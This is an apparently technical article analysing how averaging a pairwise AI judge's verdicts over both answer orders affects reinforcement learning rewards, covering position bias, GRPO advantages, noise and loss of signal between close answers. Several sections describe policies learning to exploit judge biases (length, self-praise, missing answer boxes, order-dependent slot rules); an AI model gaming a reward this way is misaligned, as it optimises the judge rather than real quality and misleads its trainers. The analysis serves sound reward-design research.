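# Averaging a pairwise AI judge over both presentation orders when its verdict is a reinforcement learning reward

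## Pairwise judges as rewards and the practice of judging both orders

A pairwise judge is a language model that is given two answers to the same prompt and either picks the better one or scores each. Researchers use these judges to compare chatbots and to train them. In training, the verdict serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, generates many answers and shifts towards those that earned high rewards.

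Many pairwise judges favour the answer in a particular slot, either first or second in the prompt, regardless of what the answers contain. The part of a preference that depends on the slot rather than the answer is called position bias. A common remedy is swap averaging, which shows the judge the same two answers in both orders and averages the two results for each answer. This remedy comes from evaluation, where the answers are fixed beforehand, whereas during training the policy keeps changing its answers towards whatever the judge rewards.

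### How a verdict trains a policy

A short program can check the answer to a sum with a known result and assign the reward, but no such program exists for a letter of condolence or a summary of a long post. Developers long relied on human raters for these tasks, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the raters with a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this change as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with the probability that a model does.

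*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the training loop. The policy writes several answers, called rollouts, to one prompt (eight in the paper's runs). In the exhaustive scheme, the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. Each of n answers therefore takes part in 2(n − 1) comparisons, and its reward is its average score over all of them. With eight answers, each reward averages 14 scores, and each prompt requires 56 judge calls, two for each of the 28 pairs.

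A scheme with fewer judge calls picks one rollout at random as a pivot and compares each of the others only with the pivot, again in both orders. That takes 14 calls, but the reward of every answer except the pivot depends on just two scores, one from each slot. A trainer can also compare every rollout with the same outside reference answer, such as one from an older model.

The rewards do not yet tell the policy which way to move. A reward of 0.6 is good if the other answers earned 0.3 and poor if they earned 0.9. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) therefore measures each answer against its own group. For G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

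Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / (std(r) + δ)

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. An answer with a positive advantage scored above the group mean and one with a negative advantage scored below it, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy updates, explains. Earlier methods trained a second network, the critic, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it.

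Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the judge had added 0.1 to all four rewards, the advantages would be the same. An answer's advantage is often simpler to think of as its reward minus the average reward of the *other* answers in the group. Before division by the standard deviation, this differs from the GRPO version only by the factor G/(G − 1), where G is the number of answers in the group, so the sign stays the same.

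The update then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. GRPO clips the change to keep each step small, and a penalty on the policy's distance from a reference model, usually the initial policy, limits drift over many steps. The updated policy writes new answers for the judge to compare, and the loop repeats. Aggarwal and colleagues run it for up to 1,000 steps.

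### Position bias in one pair of answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) defines position bias as a model's tendency to favor certain positions over others, and gives an example. GPT-4 judged two bulleted lists of similar length, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, that answered a question about business etiquette norms in Japan. When GPT-3.5's list came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed, citing its advice on dress code and language. When Vicuna's list came first, GPT-4 preferred that one as more detailed, citing its advice on titles and eye contact. The lists were identical in both trials, and each explanation is plausible by itself, so a reader who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it.

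Asking the judge to ignore the order is not enough. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) put such an instruction in the prompt, and verdicts still reversed when they swapped the responses.

Let p₁ be the probability that the judge prefers answer A when A is in the first slot, and p₂ the probability that it prefers A when A is in the second. A judge unaffected by order has p₁ = p₂ for every pair. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) states an equivalent condition and counts any departure from it as position bias.

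Probabilities are awkward to add and subtract, because they run into a wall at 0 and at 1. Log-odds have no such wall. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at an even chance, positive above it and negative below. In the simplest model of a biased judge, only two things move the log-odds in favour of A:

ℓ₁ = q + b when A is first, and ℓ₂ = q − b when A is second.

Here q is the quality gap, the difference in judged merit between the two answers with slot effects removed, and b is the bonus the judge gives to the first slot (negative if it favours the second). For example, if p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.4, the log-odds are about 2.2 and −0.4. Half their sum gives q ≈ 0.9, and half their difference gives b ≈ 1.3. The pair's order sensitivity, which is how far the preference moves when the answers swap places, is 2b, or about 2.6.

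A verdict flips whenever the bonus is larger than the quality gap, as it is here. Flips should therefore be most common between answers of similar quality, which is what Wang and colleagues found with GPT-4.

### Rules for handling the order

Trainers and evaluators can turn a judge's verdicts into one result for answer A in several ways. The table applies each to the pair above, with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.4. For the rule that needs numerical scores, suppose the judge gives A an 8 in the first slot and a 7 in the second.

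| Rule | Result for answer A | In the example | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, A always first | p₁ | 0.9 | 1 |
| Random order | p₁ or p₂, each with chance ½ | 0.9 or 0.4 | 1 |
| Mean of the two probabilities | (p₁ + p₂) / 2 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Mean of the two log-odds | (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 2 | 0.90, a probability of 0.71 | 2 |
| Mean of two numerical scores | (s₁ + s₂) / 2, with s₁ and s₂ the scores of A in each slot | 7.5 | 2 |
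| Tie rule | 1 if A wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, ½ otherwise | ½ | 2 |
| Discarding flipped pairs | 1 if A wins in both orders, 0 if it loses in both, no result otherwise | none | 2 |

Judging in a fixed order leaves the full position bias in the result. Random order has the same expected value as the mean of the two probabilities, 0.65, with half as many judge calls, but each single verdict still carries the bias of the randomly chosen order. Zheng and colleagues call random order the more aggressive option and consider it effective at a large scale, where the errors can average out. They call the tie rule conservative and use it in their own experiments.

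Averaging the log-odds over the two orders gives a different result from averaging the probabilities. In the simple model, averaging the log-odds cancels b and leaves exactly q. Averaging the probabilities gives a result closer to an even chance, 0.65 instead of 0.71.

The judge's output determines which rules are available. If the judge only names a winner, p₁ and p₂ can only be 0 or 1, so the log-odds are infinite and the mean of the two probabilities becomes the tie rule. If the judge scores both answers, their average scores can be compared. For example, if B received a 6 and an 8 in the two readings, its mean of 7 loses to A's 7.5, even though each answer won once.

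The tie rule and discarding differ more in training than in evaluation. In training, an answer's reward is the average of its comparison results. A tie counts as ½ in that average, while a discarded pair is left out, so an answer whose every comparison flips has no reward value.

### Where the practice came from

Swap averaging began as a way to correct chatbot rankings. By 2023, GPT-4 and ChatGPT were commonly used to judge which of two chatbots answered better. Wang and colleagues showed that the order of the answers in the prompt could strongly influence which one won. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions when its answers were in the favourable position. Their remedy, Balanced Position Calibration, averages numerical scores over both orders. The judge writes an explanation and then scores both answers, k times in each order, and each answer's final score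 is the mean of its 2k scores.

They tested the remedy against the majority verdict of three human annotators on the same 80 questions. The most informative comparison uses six judgments per question in both conditions. With the answers in random order, the combined verdict agreed with the annotators 60.9% of the time for GPT-4 and 55.6% for ChatGPT. With three judgments in each order, agreement rose to 62.5% and 58.7%. Those gains amount to between one and three questions out of 80, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that balancing the two orders works better than randomizing them. Most of the improvement over the older method, which asked for a single score without an explanation first (52.7% and 44.4%), came from the explanations and the repeated sampling.

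The tie rule of Zheng and colleagues dates from the same year and served the same purpose for MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots. When they put worked examples into the judge's prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders more often, but they warned that high consistency may not mean high accuracy. This caution applies to every rule in the table, because a judge can be wrong in both orders.

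The judges in these results are now several generations old, but the procedure was soon used in training. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues asked a PaLM 2 model which of two answers was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to the tokens "1" and "2". They repeated the question with the answers reversed and averaged the two distributions. This is the mean of the two probabilities in the table, and it gives a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4 rather than just a winner. In *HRLAIF* (2024), the judge instead gave both answers numerical scores in each order, and the answer with the higher average score counted as preferred.

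Lee and colleagues used their averaged labels to train a separate reward model, which then scored the policy's answers one at a time. Because that model did not compare answers, position bias could reach the policy only through errors left in the labels, which covered answers written before the reinforcement learning began. Lee and colleagues also tried a version in which the language model itself supplied the reward during training, but it rated single answers from 1 to 10, so there was no order to correct. Neither method used a swap-averaged verdict directly as the reward. In the pairwise schemes of Aggarwal and colleagues, the judge compares the policy's fresh answers at every step, and the average over both orders is used directly to compute the advantage.

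### Two open questions

When an AI judge's verdicts are used as live rewards instead of labels, a policy will find and exploit a bias that its own words can trigger. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the judge's reward as R_AI(x) = R*(x) + δ(x), where R* is the true quality and δ is a bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers. More data does not average δ away, since it depends on the text, and the optimiser pushes up both terms because it receives only their sum. The survey contrasts this with human error, which it treats as random noise around the truth. Length sways human raters too, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, so human error is not purely random, but the argument about optimisation still holds.

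A policy cannot exploit pure position bias, because the trainer assigns the slots and nothing the policy writes can change them. This may not be enough to make swap averaging reliable during training. The method earned its reputation on answers that were not adapted to the judge, whereas reinforcement learning shifts a policy over many steps toward whatever raises its score. We therefore need a reason to expect the correction to hold under that optimization, both for the verdict on a single pair and for the advantage, which determines how the policy is updated.

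The second question arises because the effects of slot and text may not be separate. A content bias is a judge's preference for some feature of the text beyond its merit, and its size may depend on the answer's slot, which is called a content-order interaction. For example, a judge might give a confident tone a great deal of credit in the second slot and hardly any in the first. The policy cannot control its slot, but it can change how confident it sounds, which gives it some control over the slot effect. The simple model assumes a constant b, so it cannot show whether averaging over both orders still protects training in this case.

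## Theory: why a policy cannot learn to exploit a slot it does not choose

If the trainer assigns slots without regard to the text, every kind of answer appears in the favoured slot equally often. The policy then cannot improve its chance of getting that slot by changing what it writes, so position bias does not push it toward any kind of answer, however long training lasts.

### The argument step by step

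For each prompt, the policy first writes a complete answer y. The trainer then tosses a coin to decide whether y goes before or after the competing answer. The judge compares the two and gives y a reward R(y, s), where s is y's slot. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes a short program that works this way. It takes two finished answers, randomly swaps them or leaves them in place, calls the judge, and maps the winner back to its original label.

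The toss is fair and takes no account of the text, so the expected reward of y is the mean over both slots:

R̄(y) = ½ R(y, 1) + ½ R(y, 2).

Let D(y) = ½ [R(y, 1) − R(y, 2)], half the difference between y's rewards in the two slots. The reward for y is then R̄(y) + D(y) in the first slot and R̄(y) − D(y) in the second.

A policy gradient update multiplies the reward by ∇ log π(y), the direction in the model's parameters that makes y more likely. Over many answers and tosses, the expected update is

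E[R(y, s) ∇ log π(y)] = E[R̄(y) ∇ log π(y)] + E[±D(y) ∇ log π(y)].

The last term is zero because plus and minus are equally likely for any given answer, so their contributions cancel whatever the size of D(y). That leaves R̄(y), which swap averaging computes directly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this average as the reward during training. Its judge compares each sampled answer with a reference that the policy writes by always taking its most likely next word. The answer earns half a point for each slot in which it wins.

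Random order and swap averaging therefore have the same expected gradient. Subtracting the average reward of the other answers in the group doesn't change this, because the expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values. When the judge compares two answers from the same group, one takes the first slot and the other the second, which correlates the noise in their rewards but doesn't change the expected values.

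An older theorem gives a similar result for agents in general. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, consider a controller for a wireless network whose reward depends heavily on how many customers are online. They split the reward into a part that the agent's actions affect and a part they don't. Any policy that is optimal for the first part is also optimal for the sum, so the second part doesn't change which policy is best, though the controller may need many trials to average out the variation it adds.

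The theorem requires the two parts to add, which for a judge means that the slot bonus is the same size for every answer. It does not require a fair coin toss to choose the order. If the trainer put answers first 70% of the time, the expected reward would be R̄(y) + 0.4 D(y), and a constant D would not affect what the policy learns. The toss needs to be fair when D varies with the text.

Neither argument shows that R̄ is a good measure of quality. If the judge overrates a confident tone in one or both slots, some of that overrating stays in the average.

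### A constant bonus under a fixed order

A constant bonus also cancels out when the trainer never randomizes the order. If the policy's answer always goes first, against an outside reference answer, the bonus raises every reward equally and leaves the advantages unchanged.

The four answers in the table deserve rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The first slot adds 0.15 and the second subtracts 0.15. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three.

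| Slots of the four answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| No slot bonus | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | −0.40, −0.13, 0.13, 0.40 |
| All first | 0.35, 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 | −0.40, −0.13, 0.13, 0.40 |
| First, second, first, second | 0.35, 0.25, 0.75, 0.65 | −0.20, −0.33, 0.33, 0.20 |
| Second, first, second, first | 0.05, 0.55, 0.45, 0.95 | −0.60, 0.07, −0.07, 0.60 |
| Both orders, averaged | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | −0.40, −0.13, 0.13, 0.40 |

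If the four answers are assigned to the first, second, first and second slots, the ranking is wrong for that step. The update pushes hardest towards the third answer, although the fourth is better, and hardest away from the second, although the first is worse. The opposite draw wrongly raises the probability of the second answer and lowers that of the third. The two draws are equally likely, and averaging their advantages gives the correct values. Swap averaging takes this average within a single step, whereas random order relies on later steps to supply the opposite draw.

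Such errors are common in this example. Of the 16 ways to assign slots to four answers, 11 put at least one pair in the wrong order, because the 0.30 difference between slots exceeds the 0.20 gap between neighbouring answers. A judge with little bias on average can still make these errors. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a related effect from reordering the criteria in a scoring rubric rather than the answers. The top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased judge. The paper attributes this to variation from item to item, which an average bias hides.

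Under a fixed order, a purely positional judge can at worst waste the training step. If it always picks the first slot and the policy's answers are always first, they all receive a reward of 1. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, proves that a group with identical rewards contributes no gradient under GRPO. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model, if the trainer uses one, still acts on the policy.

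A bonus cancels exactly if it is constant on the reward scale. If it is constant in log-odds instead, it changes the reward less as probabilities approach 0 or 1, so it distorts the differences between rewards.

### What the second judge call buys

Since the expected gradients agree, the reason to prefer swap averaging to random order is to reduce noise. Under random order, the reward for a fixed pair of answers has two sources of variance. The toss that decides the order contributes D², and the judge contributes τ² if it samples its verdict. In the previous section's example, the judge prefers A with probability 0.9 when A is first and 0.4 when A is second. D is therefore 0.25, D² is 0.0625, and τ², averaged over the two slots, is 0.165.

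| Method | Judge calls | Variance of the reward | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict in random order | 1 | D² + τ² | 0.228 |
| Two verdicts, each in random order | 2 | (D² + τ²) / 2 | 0.114 |
| One verdict in each order | 2 | τ² / 2 | 0.083 |

With two judge calls, using each order once gives a less noisy reward than picking the order independently at random for each call, because both calls could then use the same order. If the judge reports its probabilities instead of sampling a winner, τ² is zero and swap averaging removes all the noise.

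A trainer could also use the second call to judge a new answer. Let V be the variance in R̄ between answers to the same prompt, and suppose N judge calls are available. With random order, the judge can score N answers, and the average reward has a variance of (V + D² + τ²) / N. With swap averaging, it can score half as many, and the variance is (2V + τ²) / N. By this rough measure, swap averaging is better only when D² exceeds V. In the four-answer example, V is 0.05 and D² is 0.0225, so new answers would help more. However, the calculation ignores the compute needed to generate new answers, and including it would make swap averaging compare more favourably.

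GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which the random order also affects. Without a slot bonus, the standardized advantages of the four answers are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With random order, their averages over all 16 draws are −1.19, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.19. The answers keep their ranking, but their average advantages are roughly an eighth smaller in magnitude. The exact match between random order and swap averaging therefore applies to the plain difference from the mean, which a variant called Dr. GRPO uses, and not to GRPO's standardized advantages.

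In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) analyse a related loss for right-or-wrong rewards that flip at random. They prove that the flips weaken the advantage and that training settles at a lower success rate than with clean rewards, though still above the reference model's. In their analysis, the penalty on distance from the reference model keeps its full strength while the reward signal weakens.

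Enough noise could in principle reverse learning. For binary rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that learning proceeds when J is positive, stops when it is zero and reverses when it is negative, where J is 1 minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. The judge in the example picks the worse answer 35% of the time under random order, so applying the same formula to pairs gives J = 1 − 0.35 − 0.35 = 0.30. Position bias of constant size in log-odds can never make J negative if a fair toss decides the order. When the quality gap q favours A, A is more likely to win in the slot the judge prefers than B is in that same slot, so A wins more than half the time overall.

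A single training run can nevertheless drift on noise alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rewarded a mathematics model by coin toss and proved that its advantages were symmetric around zero. A first-order estimate then predicts constant entropy (variety) in the model's answers. In the experiments, entropy fell steadily when the trainer clipped the updates and rose without clipping. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used coin-toss rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates on one fixed set of answers. Accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, but in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

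Those rewards were pure noise, whereas the slot toss is only one part of a judge's reward, so it is unlikely to have effects that large. But the runs do show that training can change a policy even when the expected gradient is zero. This is a reason to prefer swap averaging where the budget allows it, even though random order gives the policy no bias to exploit.

### Length, which the policy does choose

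A policy cannot choose its slot, but it decides how long its answer is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

J(y) = r_true(y) + B(y) + ε,

where r_true and B are the merit and bias from the previous section and ε is noise. They define reward hacking as a rise in the average of B during training while the average of r_true stays flat or falls. Their judge scores one answer at a time. For a pairwise judge, the formula needs another term, b·s, with s equal to +1 in the first slot and −1 in the second.

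Swap averaging removes b·s and reduces ε. It leaves B(y) untouched, because the answer takes its length and tone with it into both slots.

Suppose the averaged reward rises by just 0.01 for every extra 100 words, and four answers of equal merit run to 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. Their rewards might be 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values that real quality differences of 0.20 produced earlier. When only length separates the answers, even a small length bias therefore produces a full-sized update. The bias favors longer answers in every group, so its total effect over n steps grows roughly in proportion to n, while independent slot errors partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of n.

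Randomizing the order does not remove such a slope. The judges in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranked answers from five models, shown in a new random order for each call. The longer answer still won 53.7% of the 149,290 pairwise comparisons implied by the rankings. The paper calls this preference mild, and some of the advantage may be deserved, but the answers were fixed and no policy had yet lengthened them to please the judge.

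Training experiments show the difference between a noisy reward and a reward with the wrong target. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters learned to solve grade-school mathematics problems over 80 training steps. Flipping 10% of the rewards at random caused no measurable loss. With 30% flipped, two runs achieved 61% and 83% of the improvement from exact rewards. Rewarding only correct formatting produced just 30% and 16% of that improvement, although the model learned to format 97% of its answers correctly.

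A policy must produce a feature before the reward can reinforce it. Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bonus to the judge's score for one feature at a time, such as particular words or explicit self-praise, and trained a small model with GRPO on two datasets. The model exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to exploit a feature sooner if the feature appeared more often in successful answers at the start. The researchers suspect that in the other two settings the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the model to find in time.

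*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a similar contrast with a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One policy began exploiting the judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Another policy with the same judge produced only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited it. When a fair toss assigns the slots, even unlimited sampling would not help a policy learn to get the favourable one, because no answer makes that slot more likely.

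### Slot rules that let the text back in

The protection fails when the slot depends on the answer. Suppose the trainer's code puts the longer answer in each pair first. With the bonus from the four-answer example, if two answers both deserve 0.5, the longer one earns 0.65 and the shorter one earns 0.35. The judge has no preference for length, but the sorting rule turns its position bias into a 0.30 advantage for the longer answer, which the policy can gain by writing more.

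Sorting by an earlier score has the same effect. If a separate reward model rates the answers and the trainer puts the higher-rated one first, any phrase that inflates the reward model's score also earns the slot bonus from a judge that favours the first slot. If the judge favours the second slot, the same rule penalizes the answers the reward model rated higher. Judging both orders fixes the problem for both kinds of sorting, because each answer then appears once in each slot.

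Assigning slots by sample index, with lower-numbered answers first, seems safer. When the policy draws all its answers independently from the same distribution, the index carries no information about the text, so it works much like a random draw. But the policy can influence its slot if the numbering depends on something it controls. For example, some systems might number answers in the order they finish. Short answers finish first, so the policy could get the first slot by writing less. Shuffling the answers before pairing them prevents this.

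When the reference always occupies one slot, the policy's answers all occupy the other, so a constant bonus cancels in the group mean, as it did in the table, but any part of the slot effect that varies with the text does not. If the reference is always first, the reward is R̄(y) − D(y), and the policy can increase it by writing answers that lose less from being second but are no better. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which studies judges of generated images, warns that an evaluator that is accurate in one order and fails in the other produces a reward entangled with input order. It tests for this by measuring the difference in accuracy between the two orders. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem in training by judging every comparison with their reference in both orders.

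Reusing a verdict can undo swap averaging even though the reward formula stays the same. A trainer might judge A before B, record a 0.9 chance that A wins, and save a call by filling in the reverse order as a 0.1 chance that B wins. The average for A is then 0.9. If a real second call would have given A 0.4, the average should have been 0.65. This does no harm in expectation if a fair coin toss decided which answer went first, but if A went first because it was longer, had a lower index or served as the reference, the bias from that ordering rule returns.

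Failed judge calls can have a similar effect. A judge's reply may run past its length limit or name no winner, and the trainer may then keep only the verdict from the other order. Whether a call fails can depend on the answer being judged. If an answer tends to make the call fail when it is in the unfavourable slot, its reward would come mostly from the favourable slot, and training would reinforce whatever caused the failures. Repeating the failed call or dropping both verdicts for that pair keeps the slots balanced.

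## Theory: how averaging weakens the signal between close answers

Random order and swap averaging give the policy the same expected reward, which is an answer's mean reward over the two slots. That mean favours the better answer, but only slightly if the judge has a strong position bias and the two answers are close. The curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Position bias shifts the log-odds towards the flat ends, where a difference in quality barely changes the judge's preference.

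### The averaged preference

Judges differ in how strongly they respond to quality, so it helps to split the quality gap q of the simple model into two factors, q = gx. Here x is the gap between answers A and B in units common to all judges, and g is the judge's sensitivity, the number of log-odds its preference moves for each unit of x. The position effect b is in log-odds, as before, and s(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The judge prefers A with probability s(gx + b) when A is first and s(gx − b) when A is second, so the mean of the two probabilities is

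m(x) = ½ [s(gx + b) + s(gx − b)].

When two answers are equally good, x is zero. Since s(−b) = 1 − s(b), the two terms add up to 1, so m(0) = ½ however large the bonus is. The logistic function is increasing, so m increases with x and the better answer always gets more than ½. Averaging therefore keeps the answers in the right order if b is the same in every comparison.

The slope of the log-odds of m shows how strongly the averaged preference responds to quality. That slope is m′(x) / (m(x)[1 − m(x)]). The derivative of s is s(1 − s), so at x = 0 the numerator is g s(b)[1 − s(b)], and the denominator is ¼. The slope is then

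4g s(b)[1 − s(b)] = g(1 − D²), where D = s(b) − s(−b) = tanh(b/2).

D is the judge's net preference for the first slot when the two answers are equal, calculated as the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second. For such a pair, D is twice the D(y) of the previous section. An unbiased judge would have a slope of g.

A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a b of ln 9, or about 2.2, and a D of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Averaging over both orders therefore gives a slope that is 1 − 0.8² = 36% of an unbiased judge's. If the quality gap gx is 1, an unbiased judge picks the better answer with probability 0.73. The biased judge picks it with probability 0.96 when it comes first and 0.23 when it comes second, which average to about 0.60.

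Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive the factor 1 − D² and prove that the slope stays below g at every quality gap, not only at zero. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, reach the same result independently and give the exact shrinkage of the margin over ½:

m(x) − ½ = [s(gx) − ½] × (1 − D²) / (1 − u²D²), where u = tanh(gx/2).

The fraction equals 1 − D² for equal answers and approaches 1 as the gap grows, so close answers lose the largest share of their margin. As a result, the log-odds of averaged preferences don't add across pairs. Suppose A is better than B by 1 in log-odds and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 2. With D = 0.8, the averaged log-odds are 0.39 for A over B, 0.39 for B over C and 0.93 for A over C, which is more than the 0.78 the first two add up to. Cai and colleagues prove that, in general, no set of scores for the answers reproduces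 such preferences exactly. When all the gaps are small, though, averaging acts much like multiplying every gap by 1 − D².

The loss varies greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated position effects on a set of text summaries of about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values favour the second slot. If these effects are in log-odds, the factor 1 − D² is nearly 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.92 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The direction of the bias does not matter because D is squared.

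### Evidence from rankings of language models

Liu and colleagues tested the factor on published verdicts. Their main dataset contains 35,839 judgments, in which 18 judges compared 45 language models' answers to 990 questions. Each question is used to compare one pair of models, so setting aside questions also sets aside pairs of models.

On 594 questions, the researchers estimated a quality score for each model and used answer pairs judged in both orders to estimate each judge's position effect. On 198 other questions, they held those scores fixed and fitted each judge's sensitivity twice, once without a position term and once with the estimated position effect. If the theory holds, the first sensitivity divided by the second should be close to 1 − D².

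For 15 judges, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios was 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 3% above the predictions. For example, Llama-4-Scout's fitted sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the model included position. The other three judges, whose ratios were zero or undefined, had the largest estimated D, all above 0.9, so the test does not cover the range where the predicted loss is greatest.

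The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because 11 of the 15 judges have a predicted ratio above 0.87 and the few with a strong bias largely determine it. Part of the agreement also follows from algebra. When quality gaps are small and the better model appears equally often in each slot, fitting both curves to the same verdicts gives slopes with a ratio near 1 − D², whatever the verdicts are. The result therefore mainly shows that the approximation for close answers remains accurate at the gaps in this dataset. Tests on questions not used in the fit give better evidence that judges have this kind of position effect. Across four datasets, adding the position term lowered log loss on those questions, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, by 14% to 23%.

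The refits without a position term used single verdicts, not averages over both orders. In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues averaged the verdicts wherever a judge had seen both orders, then divided the resulting sensitivity by the position-adjusted one. The median ratio over the 15 judges was 0.93, and 11 of them were below 1. Most judges thus lost little sensitivity from swap averaging, but the ratio was 0.71 for gemma-3n-E4B and 0.54 for Llama-4-Scout, which lost nearly half.

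The study concerns ranking, where evaluators use fitted sensitivities to decide which judges to trust. A judge with a strong position bias can look insensitive when it is not. On the UltraFeedback dataset, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges by sensitivity when the fit had no position term and 15th when it had one.

Nobody trained a policy in this study, so applying its result to rewards is an inference, but a reasonable one because a swap-averaged reward has the same formula, m(x). The loss of signal could be larger in training, since one policy's answers to a prompt are probably closer in quality than answers from different models.

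A judge with a strong position bias can also be poor at judging quality. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges compare 500 answers with a fixed alternative in both orders. After separating out the position bias, they correlated each judge's preference with the quality gap according to GPT-4's scores. The correlation was 0.44 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.37 for Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.10 for Nemotron-3-Nano, which had the largest position bias. Removing the shrinkage would recover little quality signal from such a judge.

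### How much signal each rule keeps

Averaging the two probabilities shrinks the margin between close answers, but other ways of combining the two orders behave differently. The table compares three methods for the judge with D = 0.8. The mean of the log-odds is shown as a probability. Random order has the same expected values as the mean of the probabilities.

| Quality gap gx | Mean of log-odds | Mean of probabilities | Share of the margin over ½ that the mean of probabilities keeps | Tie rule, deterministic judge |
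|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 37% | ½ |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 42% | ½ |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 57% | ½ |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 76% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 95% | 1 |

Averaging the log-odds cancels b, so the result matches that of an unbiased judge. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) proves the same for a choice among any number of options, provided that each option occupies every position once and the position effect is additive, which the report calls an approximation. With longer lists of options, reversing the list after this correction still changed the answer for 13.8% of items in one classification dataset and 18.3% in another. With only two answers, a reversal cannot change the average, so it cannot reveal any error that a failure of the additive model adds to the estimated quality gap.

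This rule requires access to the judge's probabilities, which must be accurate near 0 and 1. Changing a probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 barely affects a mean of probabilities but adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than the whole position effect in the table. A judge that writes out its reasoning first may be almost certain of the final token, so small errors in that token's probability could cause large errors in the reward.

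The tie rule loses the most information when the judge is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the answer it finds more probable. If the quality gap between two answers is smaller than the position effect, swapping their order flips this judge's verdict. The pair then counts as a tie, and the reward carries no information about which answer is better. Once the gap exceeds the position effect, the better answer receives the full point, which also rewards the policy for writing answers that win in both orders.

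Averaging can remove much of the reward signal within a group of answers. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 in log-odds, and the judge compares every pair. If b is 2.2, only the comparison between the best and the worst produces a winner. The average rewards are 0.33, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.67, so the two middle answers both have an advantage of zero, even though one is clearly better than the other. An unbiased deterministic judge would give rewards of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

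If the judge samples its two verdicts independently, A wins both orders with probability p₁p₂, and the verdicts disagree with probability p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂. The tie rule counts each disagreement as ½, so the expected reward is (p₁ + p₂) / 2, the mean of the two probabilities. The threshold therefore comes from reducing each order to its most likely verdict, not from counting disagreements as ties.

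*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured a related loss on pairwise rankings with a three-point scale. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two verdicts scored 56.7. Combining the two distributions before taking the most likely verdict scored 73.1. With the mean in place of the most likely verdict, the score was 73.2 either way.

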